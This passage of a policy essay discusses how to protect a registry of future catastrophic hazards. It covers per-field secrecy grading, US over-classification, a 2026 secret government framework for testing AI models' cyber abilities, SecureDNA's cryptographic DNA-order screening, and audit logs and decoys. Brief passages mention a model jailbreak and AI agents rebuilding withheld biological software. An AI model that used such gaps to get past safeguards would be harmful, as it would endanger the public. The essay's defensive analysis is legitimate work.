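| Warning signs | Open | A farmer may be the first to see them |
| Countermeasures | Open | Seed companies have to grow the resistant varieties |
| Mechanism | Closed | Only the few people who design and test countermeasures need it |

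Grading each field separately is the simplest protection against over-classification. If graders had to give the whole entry one grade, it would take the grade of its most dangerous field, and the farmer would never see the warning signs. Across 200 entries with five fields each, grading by entry could close all 1,000 fields, while grading by field might close only the 200 mechanism fields.

A field's grade will vary from entry to entry. When the idea itself is the main danger, graders may also have to close the existence field.

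Open fields can also reveal what is in closed ones. If the countermeasures field recommends breeding wheat for one unusual trait, a plant pathologist may guess what the disease would attack. Suppose each of the four open fields has an independent 2% chance of revealing the mechanism. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%, which would expose the mechanism in about 16 of the 200 entries. Graders therefore have to judge the open fields together, along with whatever is already public. One check is to ask a vetted specialist who has not seen the mechanism to guess it from the open fields. If the guess is right, the wording has to change.

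AI may make such guesses easier. Developers of biological software sometimes withhold details to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such software from incomplete public information.

### Hazards that do not exist yet

Researchers can test a grade for data by comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without them. Testing a grade for a future weapon would mean building the weapon, which a registry is supposed to prevent. Graders therefore have to rely on expert opinion, and they have little to check it against. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a book chapter on accidents and attacks, says that data on biological attacks are "scarcer still" than data on accidents. Experts can disagree even about past events. In a 2024 study cited in the chapter, most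 experts thought COVID-19 had a natural origin, but about a fifth put the chance of some other origin above 50%. Estimates for a technology that nobody has built are likely to vary at least as much, so a grade should come with a range and the reasons behind it.

The grades also reveal information. If 10 of the 200 entries have the top grade, somebody who steals only the titles and grades can concentrate on those 10 ideas instead of all 200. A change of grade can be just as revealing, because an entry that moves up after years in a lower tier suggests that somebody has found a way to make the idea work.

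The custodian could hide the grades from everyone except the people who control access, but readers would still notice which entries were hardest to open. Giving every entry in a compartment the same outward label would solve that but restrict the milder ones too tightly. The custodian could instead base the visible grade only on how much harm the hazard would do and keep the feasibility estimate in a closed field. Outsiders can often work out the scale of harm themselves, whereas feasibility is what an attacker most wants to know. However, a far-fetched catastrophe would then get the same label as an equally harmful practical one, and approved readers without access to the closed field could not tell which to work on first.

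## Keeping secrecy from spreading

Grading field by field would leave most of the invented registry open on its first day, but it might not stay open. The best-documented system of secrecy is the US government's, and official reviewers have complained since the 1950s that it restricts too much.

### Why restriction grows

A grader who releases something harmful may lose a job or face prosecution, but one who restricts something harmless will probably never learn of the mistake, because the people who could have used the information do not know it exists. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, described these incentives in US agencies, where sharing information could bring criminal, civil or internal penalties and brought few rewards. The commissioners wrote that "no one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information."

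A self-protective grader can close many fields that the public would want open. Let p be the chance that opening a field would do harm, L the loss from wrongly opening it, and W the loss from wrongly closing it. Closing the field is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, that is, when p is above W / (L + W). If a wrongful release is nine times as bad for the public as a wrongful restriction, graders should close fields with more than a 10% chance of harm. But if a wrongful release is 999 times as bad for the grader personally, the grader will close anything above 0.1%. If each of the registry's 800 open fields has a 2% chance of doing harm, the grader would close all of them, even though the public would want them all open.

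The public's own ratio could be far higher than nine for a workable method of mass killing, and extreme caution might be right. But a frightened grader will be just as cautious about the warning signs that a farmer needs.

New documents also inherit the markings of old ones. In the US system, an original decision classifies information for the first time, while a derivative decision carries an existing marking into a new document. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) reported about 22,000 original Top Secret decisions in 1995 and about 374,000 derivative ones. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the US government, counted roughly 58,000 original decisions at all levels in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones. It later dropped these counts because agencies could not make them reliably.

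Copying a marking also copies any mistake in it. Suppose an analyst writes a briefing from six fields that should be open, and graders wrongly restrict 10% of such fields. If the errors are independent, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) that the briefing inherits at least one needless restriction. A second briefing that cites the first may inherit it too, even if its author used none of the restricted sentences.

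Agencies also withhold pieces of information that are harmless alone, because somebody might combine them. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and it is sometimes correct, as with the plant pathologist who could guess a disease's mechanism from the advice on countermeasures. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen argued that agencies were using the theory in ways that courts could hardly test. A judge cannot know what other pieces an adversary holds. The registry's 800 open fields form 319,600 pairs, and a cautious grader can nearly always imagine a pair that reveals something. A custodian could require the grader to name the other piece and state in writing what the two would reveal together.

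Finally, governments spend little on declassification. ISOO put the cost of the US classification system at $18.4 billion in 2017, of which only about $100 million, roughly 0.5%, went to declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on releasing records, reported in *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) that one intelligence agency was producing about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months, and that reviewing that much by hand would have taken some two million people a year.

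Ordinary requests for public records face similar delays. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of Freedom of Information Act requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. Simple requests took an average of 171 days even at the Department of Education, which presumably handles little secret material. A guaranteed deadline, like the one proposed for Biosecurity Data Levels, works only if there is funding for enough reviewers to meet it.

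### What reviewers found in marked documents

Estimates of how much the US government over-classifies depend heavily on who read which documents. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read for the commission should not have been classified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that the share might be about half. Both figures were impressions, but Kean and Haave had each read a great deal of classified material.

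ISOO measured over-classification in 2006, after a researcher noticed that agencies had been quietly removing old records from the open shelves of the National Archives. They had withdrawn more than 25,000. ISOO's auditors examined 1,353 of these and judged that 64% met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The sample contained only records that agencies had deliberately withdrawn, some of them decades old, so the rate of over-classification could be quite different for new documents.

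The figure is higher for appeals. Since 1996 an interagency panel has heard appeals against agencies' refusals to release documents, and it has released more text in roughly seven cases out of ten. But people appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents are old.

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspectors general of agencies that classify information to evaluate their agencies' classification practices twice, by September 2013 and September 2016. The results were milder than Kean's remark suggests. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general reported no sign of widespread misclassification, although some documents restricted unclassified information and many officials misunderstood the rules. The Defense Department's inspector general also found some over-classified documents.

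These findings do not really contradict Kean. An inspector mostly checks whether a marking follows the guide or the source document, so a marking that follows an overly strict guide passes. Kean was asking whether the information needed protection at all, and no public study appears to have checked this for a random sample of new secrets. A registry's custodian should have auditors check both whether markings follow the guide and whether the information needs protection, because a registry could pass the first check even if half its closed fields ought to be open.

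### A closed test for AI models

In one 2026 case, restriction spread within months. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not describe the framework as classified.

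A week later, officials reportedly paused public reports from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the order had not mentioned. CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, had been testing models and publishing some of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said that the pause would last while the government implemented the order. Officials were reportedly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would go on testing models internally.

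There is a real security argument for some of this. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order but grants that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to pass a published test without making it any safer, and a public ranking of models by hacking ability would be useful to criminals choosing one. But the argument is much better for some parts of the system than for others:

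| Material | Status | Case for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Secret under the order | Strong, since adversaries could study them for gaps |
| CAISI's evaluations | Largely unpublished since June | Mixed, since attackers and buyers can both use them |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld | Fair, since thieves would know who has early access to powerful models |
| Rules for taking part | Withheld | Weak, except for any passages about tests or security arrangements |

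Complaints came from both parties in Congress. The Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote on 26 June to ask that officials let CAISI publish its research where possible. He accepted that adversaries might steal technology and that the NSA's expertise was essential. But he pointed out that CAISI's public reports had identified security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them.

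On 3 August, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked in a letter for the standards, the legal authority and any route of appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their main example was an order of 12 June that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut both models off for everyone. The government did not disclose its reason at the time, and the senators say officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards. They argued that customers who cannot predict such decisions may turn to Chinese models, so secrecy could harm the security it was meant to protect.

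The halt at CAISI was only partial. A July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, by CAISI and its British counterpart, was on a government website. The Democratic representative Khanna (2026) cited it on 13 August when he asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked the reports. He complained partly about what the newer evaluations reportedly left out, such as findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

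The framework became the larger dispute. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported an official's explanation that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that staff went over the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Only companies taking part would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so researchers and allied governments did not know what the framework contained.

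Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on X that the most important technology in the world could not have "secret, voluntary rules". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported a worry that the government was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. Hickok contrasted the process with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records.

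The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. Under its proposal, the tests would stay secret, but federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities would check the assessments. The government would also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would add time and cost, but it seems to fit the security argument better than keeping everything secret.

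The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote that the group acted because the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or the public. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because Congress would soon vote on related legal protections and new models were already going through review.

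The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Then, on 30 October, officials refused to release the key documents, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* calls an agreement struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of what they withheld:

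- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which officials cited for the programme's legal authority
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model

Officials claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited exemptions for commercial secrets and internal deliberation. They said they could not separate out a single releasable passage.

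That last claim is the hardest to believe about the framework, which was supposed to tell companies how to take part. Much of it probably concerns confidentiality, intellectual property and who contacts whom. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified did not mean public. The official may have been speaking loosely, or somebody may have classified the document later, which US rules allow under certain conditions. Nobody outside can tell, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

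By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director. The Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared that this would let politics soften its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. On 24 November the centre requested comments, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on draft guidance for measuring how far AI helps people do a task. This guidance does not replace the missing results. The framework was still secret in early December.

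The causes above explain some of this. The framework sits beside a classified benchmark, and officials seem to have treated the whole programme as though it were classified too. But participating companies also benefit from rules their rivals cannot read, and officials avoid defending the rules in public. Better incentives for graders would not help much if the people in charge want the secrecy for their own reasons. A registry would therefore also need some protection from its own managers, which is a reason for its founding rules to specify what must always stay public, starting with the rules themselves.

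### Remedies and their record

Expiry dates have worked best so far. Between 1980 and 1994 the US government declassified about 12 or 13 million pages a year. In 1995 President Clinton ordered that historically valuable records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency could justify an exemption. Agencies declassified 196 million pages in 1996 and 204 million in 1997, a scale that years of requests had not achieved.

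It also led to mistakes. Some of the released files contained information on nuclear weapons, and Congress responded by requiring much slower checks. The annual total had fallen to 28 million pages by 2004, although part of the drop was probably because agencies had dealt with the easy records first.

Automatic release would be reckless for a registry, because a method of mass killing does not become harmless after 25 years. A date could trigger a review instead. If each of the 200 closed mechanism fields came up every five years, reviewers would have 40 to consider a year, which is manageable. But they could fall behind, leaving every overdue field closed. A custodian could make such delays inconvenient for the people causing them by accepting no new closed fields, except in an emergency, until reviewers had cleared the overdue ones.

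Requiring written reasons has done less to limit secrecy. Since 1995 American officials have had to give a reason for each original classification decision, but they can simply cite a broad category, such as foreign relations. For derivative decisions, which are nearly all of them, they need only name the source. A useful reason would cover what harm would follow from release, who could cause it and what would make the restriction unnecessary. Writing such reasons for a registry's 200 fields is a few weeks' work, but no government could write them for 49 million documents, so this remedy may suit a registry better than it suited the United States.

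US agencies have also marked the classification of each paragraph in their documents for decades. The marks let a later writer reuse an open paragraph without having to classify the new document at the old one's level, and they show a reviewer what can be released. But inspectors have repeatedly found missing or incorrect marks, and even correct marks don't help if officials withhold the whole document anyway. The senators who wanted an open answer with a secret annex were asking for the same separation of open and secret material.

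A 2009 executive order requires agencies to inspect samples of their own classified documents, but agencies checking themselves have a reason to be lenient. Outside audits look more promising, since agencies accepted new limits on taking records off the open shelves after ISOO's audit in 2006. An audit of a registry could be small. If outside experts examined 50 of the 200 closed fields and thought that 10 should be open, the share of all closed fields that should be open would probably be between 10% and 30%. That estimate is too rough to compare one year with the next, but precise enough to tell a careful registry from a badly over-classified one. The auditors should sample open fields too, since graders who feared only being accused of excessive secrecy would start to release too much. Each audit also brings in more readers, which adds some risk of a leak.

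Rewards for challenging a grade are nearly untested. American officials may formally challenge a marking, and the rules forbid retaliation, but agencies have generally reported fewer than a thousand challenges a year, compared with tens of millions of decisions. The 2010 Act let agencies consider accurate classification when awarding cash bonuses, but there is little public evidence that this changed anyone's behaviour. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice, suggested small cash prizes for successful challenges. A registry could try this cheaply, but readers could challenge only what they could see, so auditors would have to challenge the grades of fields closed to nearly everyone.

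No one seems to have tried capping the share of restricted material on a large scale. The closest precedent is a cut in the number of US officials who may make original classification decisions, from more than 5,000 in 1995 to fewer than 2,000 in 2017. Over roughly the same period, the annual count of all classification decisions rose from about 6 million to 49 million. Part of the rise came from including email in the count, but having fewer original classifiers did not stop officials from copying old markings.

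A custodian could get around a cap on closed fields just as easily. If no more than 20% of the registry's 1,000 fields could be closed, adding 100 trivial open fields would let the custodian close 20 more. A strict cap could also force graders to release something dangerous because the limit had been reached. It would be better to have outsiders review the grades whenever the closed share passed 20%. The custodian should also publish the number of closed fields alongside the percentage, so that adding trivial fields couldn't hide an increase in closed ones.

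## Splitting the contents so that no one holds them all

After careful grading, the invented registry still has 200 closed fields, one for each hazard's mechanism. Some people have to work with those fields, but nobody needs to read them all. A custodian can divide them among readers, load them into a database that people can query without seeing its contents, or keep them in a room or computer system that only checked results can leave.

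### Dividing entries by subject or by field

Dividing the registry by subject, as its ten compartments do, gives each reader all the information on 20 hazards. That suits a wheat breeder, who wants to know everything about the wheat disease and nothing about cyberweapons. The division limits what one reader can leak, but it also hides connections between subjects.

A custodian could instead divide each mechanism field into parts. One part might describe how the hazard would cause damage, and another the technical advances still missing before anyone could build it. The breeder needs only the first part, while an analyst who watches scientific journals for early warnings needs only the second and could read it for all 200 entries. If a dozen hazards in different compartments depended on the same missing advance, the analyst would notice, whereas readers confined to one subject might see only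 one or two of them.

A disloyal analyst could then leak part of the entry for 200 hazards instead of the whole entry for 20. This is better only if the parts are much less dangerous separately, and often they won't be. The missing advance alone may suggest the hazard, and when the idea itself is the danger, there is nothing to divide. Whoever divides an entry also has to read all of it. A sensible default is to divide the registry by subject, and to let an analyst read one part of the entries across all subjects only where a specialist who sees that part cannot guess the rest.

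### A list that nobody can read

DNA suppliers have mostly checked orders against published lists. The 2024 US framework required them to look for sequences whose best match was an agent on a federal control list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a post from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list and the algorithm for recognising dangerous sequences. Certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The policy binds only buyers with federal research funding and takes full effect in October 2027.

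A published list is fine for smallpox, which everyone knows is dangerous, but adding a little-known hazard would advertise it. SecureDNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology* warns that this could even give an adversary a blueprint. SecureDNA is a free screening system that developed from Esvelt's idea of a private database. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

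The system compares short fragments instead of whole genomes. Its staff cut each hazardous sequence into pieces of 30 or 42 letters, and the corresponding proteins into pieces of 20 amino acids. For some hazards, they add variants that software predicts would work the same way. They delete any piece that also appears in harmless organisms, since it would cause false alarms. The supplier's software cuts each order into pieces of the same lengths. A computer can easily check whether two short pieces are identical, while judging whether an order resembles something dangerous is a hard biological problem.

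SecureDNA scrambles both the order and the list, then compares the scrambled versions. This way, the list stays secret from the supplier without the database having to see orders, which often contain trade secrets.

The scrambling uses an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random but is always the same for that input and key. "Oblivious" means that whoever holds the key applies it without seeing the input. It is a little like a notary stamping a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the letter gets a genuine stamp but the notary never reads it.

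The key is necessary because the fragments are short. Anyone who could run the function freely could scramble one guess after another and look for matches. SecureDNA gives the key to separate machines called keyservers, which limit how many fragments they will scramble for each supplier in a day.

The supplier's software blinds a fragment to hide it from the keyservers. Suppose the fragment corresponds to the number 10 and the secret key is 3. The scrambled form should then be 10³, or 1,000.

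1. The supplier picks a random number, say 2, and sends 10², or 100.
2. The keyserver raises 100 to the power of 3 and returns 1,000,000.
3. The supplier undoes its own step by taking the square root, which gives 1,000.

The keyserver received only 100, which could have come from 10 with a random number of 2, or from 100 with a random number of 1. In general, the software converts a fragment x to a number M(x) and picks a random β. The keyserver turns M(x)^β into M(x)^(βk), and the software then removes β to get M(x)^k. With ordinary numbers, the supplier could easily work out the key from 100 and 1,000,000, so the real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

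### Sharing the key

If a single keyserver held the key, anyone who stole it could decode the whole list. SecureDNA therefore divides the key using Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is y = 3 + 2x, the key is 3. Three servers each get one point on the line, (1, 5), (2, 7) or (3, 9). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. For example, the first two points give the key as 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. One point alone is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

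The servers can even use the key, 3, without any machine holding it. The server with 5 raises the blinded number, 100, to the power of 2 × 5, and the server with 7 raises it to the power of −7. The supplier multiplies the results and gets 100¹⁰ × 100⁻⁷ = 100³, or 1,000,000, the same result a single keyserver would have returned.

A curve determined by three points would require three servers. Baum and colleagues illustrate their system with five servers, any three of which are enough. The table shows why this is attractive, assuming for illustration that each server has an independent 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year and a 10% chance of being offline at any moment.

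| Arrangement | Chance a thief gets the key | Chance the system is down |
|---|---|---|
| One server has the whole key | 5% | 10% |
| Five servers, all needed | Almost zero | 41% |
| Five servers, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The advantage depends on independence. Five servers with the same software and the same administrator could all fail together.

### The comparison and the answer

A separate database server stores scrambled forms of all the hazardous fragments. The supplier sends it the scrambled fragments of the order, and the server checks for exact matches. It then returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed receipt that records the database version. The supplier can keep the receipt as proof that it screened the order.

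| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | The order and the answer | The rest of the list |
| Keyservers | How many fragments the supplier wants to scramble | The order, the list and the scrambled results |
| Database server | The length of the order, and which scrambled fragments match | The order or the list in readable form |

Each answer still reveals whether one particular sequence is on the list, which is another reason to limit the number of questions. There are about 10¹⁸ possible fragments of 30 letters, so trying them all at 10 billion a year, the full capacity of the 2024 prototype, would take more than 100 million years. But someone who already had a good idea of what to ask would need far fewer questions, so a limit can slow the loss of information but not stop it.

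### Speed, cost and false alarms

The prototype screened a typical order faster than most web pages load and used about $8,000 of computing a year. Baum and colleagues estimated that a one-time purchase of $50,000 in hardware would let it screen all the DNA that the world's suppliers would make over the next five years.

They also tested it on more than 150,000 real orders, totaling 67 million base pairs, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. More than 99% passed. The system denied about 0.4%, and every denied sequence came from the hazard it matched or a close relative. About 6 million of the base pairs came from projects that use DNA to store computer data, and the system flagged none of them. The developers expected fewer than 100 initial denials a day worldwide, based on these results.

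The developers report no random false alarms, but only if a match to a close relative of a listed virus counts as correct. Counting it that way is defensible because nearly all those relatives cause disease in people or animals, though a laboratory with an ordinary reason to study one would still need an exemption. Nobody expected ordinary customers to be ordering weapons, so the test measured only false alarms. The developers checked for missed hazards separately, using sets of sequences that included hazards from official control lists.

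In 2024 they compared SecureDNA with conventional screening and wrote that other tools typically needed at least 200 letters to recognise a hazard, and people to review the many false matches. Other tools have since improved. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a commercial scanner that works from 50 letters, against SecureDNA's 30. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four tools on AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins and found that two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 letters. Upgrades improved the other two. SecureDNA's lead in precision has therefore probably shrunk, which leaves the secret list as its most distinctive feature.

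Price is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an overview from the Institute for Progress (IFP), calls checking sequences "the easy part", since free tools already exist. The larger problem is that too few suppliers use them, and even a well-kept secret list protects nobody if suppliers don't consult it. In IFP's model, patchy screening brings little benefit, but the benefit rises rapidly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers take part.

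### Adding a newly found hazard

SecureDNA's staff set up automatic alerts for news of dangerous pathogens and update the database daily. When a credible new hazard appears, they immediately add scrambled versions of all its 30-letter fragments. These crude entries give some protection while staff work out the likely variants and remove fragments that would cause false alarms. They then replace the crude entries with the refined ones.

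These hazards were all publicly known when Baum and colleagues wrote. The plan was to add secret hazards only after outside experts had tried hard to break the system. Only the researcher who reported a secret hazard and one approved curator would know what it was.

SecureDNA's website describes a slightly different rule, in which a minimum number of authorised experts must agree. As with decisions to publish, requiring more people to agree would prevent more mistakes, but it would also mean that more people know about the hazard. Two is probably a reasonable minimum here, because a mistaken entry only makes the system refuse a few harmless orders until somebody corrects it.

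Hidden entries are harder to correct. A scientist whose order matches a public hazard can see the match and dispute it, but nobody outside can dispute a hidden entry on its merits. A refusal could also reveal the secret, because a customer who is denied a sequence that matches no published hazard learns that somebody considers it dangerous. SecureDNA normally tells customers which part of an order matched and why it is hazardous, because they demand to know, but its developers say they treat novel hazards differently. With so few denials a day, a member of staff could handle each of these cases personally.

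An updated list also comes too late for orders that suppliers have already filled. Baum and colleagues suggest keeping scrambled records of past orders and dividing the old keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then check old orders against a hazard that nobody recognised at the time, and nobody would have read the orders before then.

### An independent security analysis

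In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined the system's source code. They presented their results at a security conference in February 2026. They did not break the cryptography, and they concluded that it protects customers' orders well. In their slides, they call SecureDNA "the most promising screening system".

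Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in authentication, the step in which machines confirm each other's identity. The servers could not verify who was contacting them as reliably as suppliers could verify the servers. This undermined the query limits that help keep the list secret. The researchers rated the risk as low, partly because the operators' monitoring would probably detect unusual activity. The developers adopted the researchers' fix, about five lines of code, in version 1.1.0.

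The developers also replied that secrecy is not very important for most of the list, since public documents already describe most known hazards. They thought it mattered mainly for the relatively few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list did not have to be secret.

The developers are right about a database full of published viruses, but a registry of future hazards would consist largely of the exceptions, so this part of its design should be stronger than SecureDNA has needed so far. Some of the planned protections, such as regularly replacing the servers' shares of the key, did not yet exist when Sherman and colleagues reviewed the system. The developers said that they could instead change the key and rebuild the database. They also rely heavily on monitoring software that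 they have not published. A registry would need monitoring for decades, and Sherman and colleagues warn that, although monitoring helps, it is expensive and organisations find it difficult to do well for many years.

A system can be insecure even if its mathematics is sound. Sherman and colleagues compare the weakness to a flaw in a well-known 1978 protocol that experts overlooked for 17 years, until an automated tool found it. SecureDNA recommends on its website that the code be published and prizes offered for finding flaws before the system is trusted with sensitive data. This is good advice for a registry too, and it would not reveal any of the entries.

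### Questions that have no yes or no

A database like SecureDNA's works only for registry entries that can be written as a particular sequence, molecule or component, and a disease that nobody has designed has no sequence to enter.

SecureDNA can cover variants of a known virus because the virus provides a starting point for predicting them. But an entry on a future technology usually describes something that a device or organism could do, and there may be many ways to make one that does it. Baum and colleagues expect a related problem even in their own field, where they think screening lists will gradually become less effective as software gets better at designing proteins unlike any in nature. Horvitz also calls for alternative approaches, although the tools in those tests did well.

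Even when someone has specified the item, a yes-or-no answer is little help to a research funder. The funder needs estimates of how soon the hazard could become practical and whether a proposed defence would work, with reasons that a reader can examine and dispute.

A hidden list is also hard to evaluate. NIST will test screening tools under the new US policy, and can do so by submitting sequences it already knows are dangerous, but those tests can't show whether the list's secret entries are sensible. SecureDNA's signed receipt likewise proves that a supplier consulted a certain version of the database, but not that the version was any good.

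Secret sharing can still protect entries that people have to read. The custodian could encrypt each of the 200 mechanism fields and divide every key among five institutions, so that opening a field required three of them to agree. A thief who broke into one institution would get nothing useful. But this protects only the stored file. A registry has to decode an entry whenever somebody reads it, unlike SecureDNA's servers, which never need to decode their list, and the reader remembers the entry afterwards.

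### Bringing the question to the data

Trusted research environments allow more complicated questions. Researchers run programs on data they cannot take away, and staff check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues point to medical examples, including OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's research platform in the UK and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. A secure reading room is the low-technology equivalent, if readers leave their phones outside and staff examine their notes.

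Medical environments commonly follow a checklist called the Five Safes:

- **People:** the environment admits only approved researchers, sometimes after training.
- **Projects:** each researcher has an agreed purpose.
- **Data:** the system holds no more detail than the work requires.
- **Settings:** the computers are isolated, and staff control what software runs on them.
- **Outputs:** nothing leaves until somebody has checked it.

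For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the final check to dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions. They would also bar researchers from taking away AI models trained on the most hazardous material, because a model can retain information from the data.

In the invented registry, a health minister's staff could ask how many of the 200 hazards a better respirator would protect against. A program would search all the entries and return a number, perhaps 34, without anyone reading the mechanisms. This works only if each entry's author recorded whether respirators would help. If an entry lacks this information, someone has to read it and make a judgement.

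An environment of this kind could also recover some of what compartments hide. No reader can compare the 18,000 pairs of entries that fall in different compartments, but a program could compare them all and flag possible duplicates or dangerous combinations. Comparing free text would probably require a language model running on an isolated computer, and a person would need to check the results. If the model flagged 100 pairs with no entries in common, one person checking them all would read the entire registry, so the custodian should divide the pairs among several checkers.

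Checking results takes time as well. If each of the 150 readers asked two questions a week and each answer took 20 minutes to check, checking would take 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. The checkers would also have to remember earlier answers. If the number of hazards that respirators stop rose from 34 to 35 just after a new entry arrived, anybody who had seen both numbers would know something about that entry. A custodian could reduce this problem by rounding the numbers or updating them only once a year.

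The medical examples show that many researchers can work this way without losing much, but those researchers mostly want statistics about large groups of patients. A registry has only 200 entries, and its readers often want to understand one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that these environments are expensive, particularly when they need the computing power to train AI models. They propose that Congress fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply. Special hardware can hide data even from the people who run the computers, but Bloomfield and colleagues consider keeping data hidden throughout a research project an unsolved problem that may be impossible to solve.

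### Logs and decoys

Some people will therefore have to read entries, and the custodian needs to know who read what. An audit log records who opens or changes an entry and when, with cryptographic signatures that make tampering evident. The log can help trace a leak, and readers who know about it may be more careful. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a log is useful only if it covers every tool and storage system, and that institutions often resist the extra administration. The log is sensitive too, because a burst of interest in one entry suggests that the entry has become important.

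Software can search the log for unusual behaviour, such as somebody downloading far more than normal shortly before leaving a job. To do this well, it needs plenty of data on normal behaviour, and a small registry provides little. If 150 readers each work 250 days a year and the software wrongly flags 1% of those days, it will raise about 375 false alarms a year. Even if one reader were a thief, nearly every alarm would concern an honest reader, and the staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

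A decoy record, a fake entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, should produce fewer false alarms because any access to it suggests a problem. In a compartment with its 20 real entries and two decoys, an intruder who copied everything would access both decoys, and one who opened five entries at random would have a 41% chance of opening at least one. If each compartment had different decoys, a decoy that appeared outside the registry would also show which compartment it came from.

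Decoys may deter even people who never open one. IFP describes how car thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, a hidden radio tracker, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. Thieves could not tell which cars those were. IFP uses the example to argue for keeping people uncertain about which DNA suppliers screen their orders, but it applies at least as well to fake entries in a registry. A custodian could announce that decoys exist without revealing how many.

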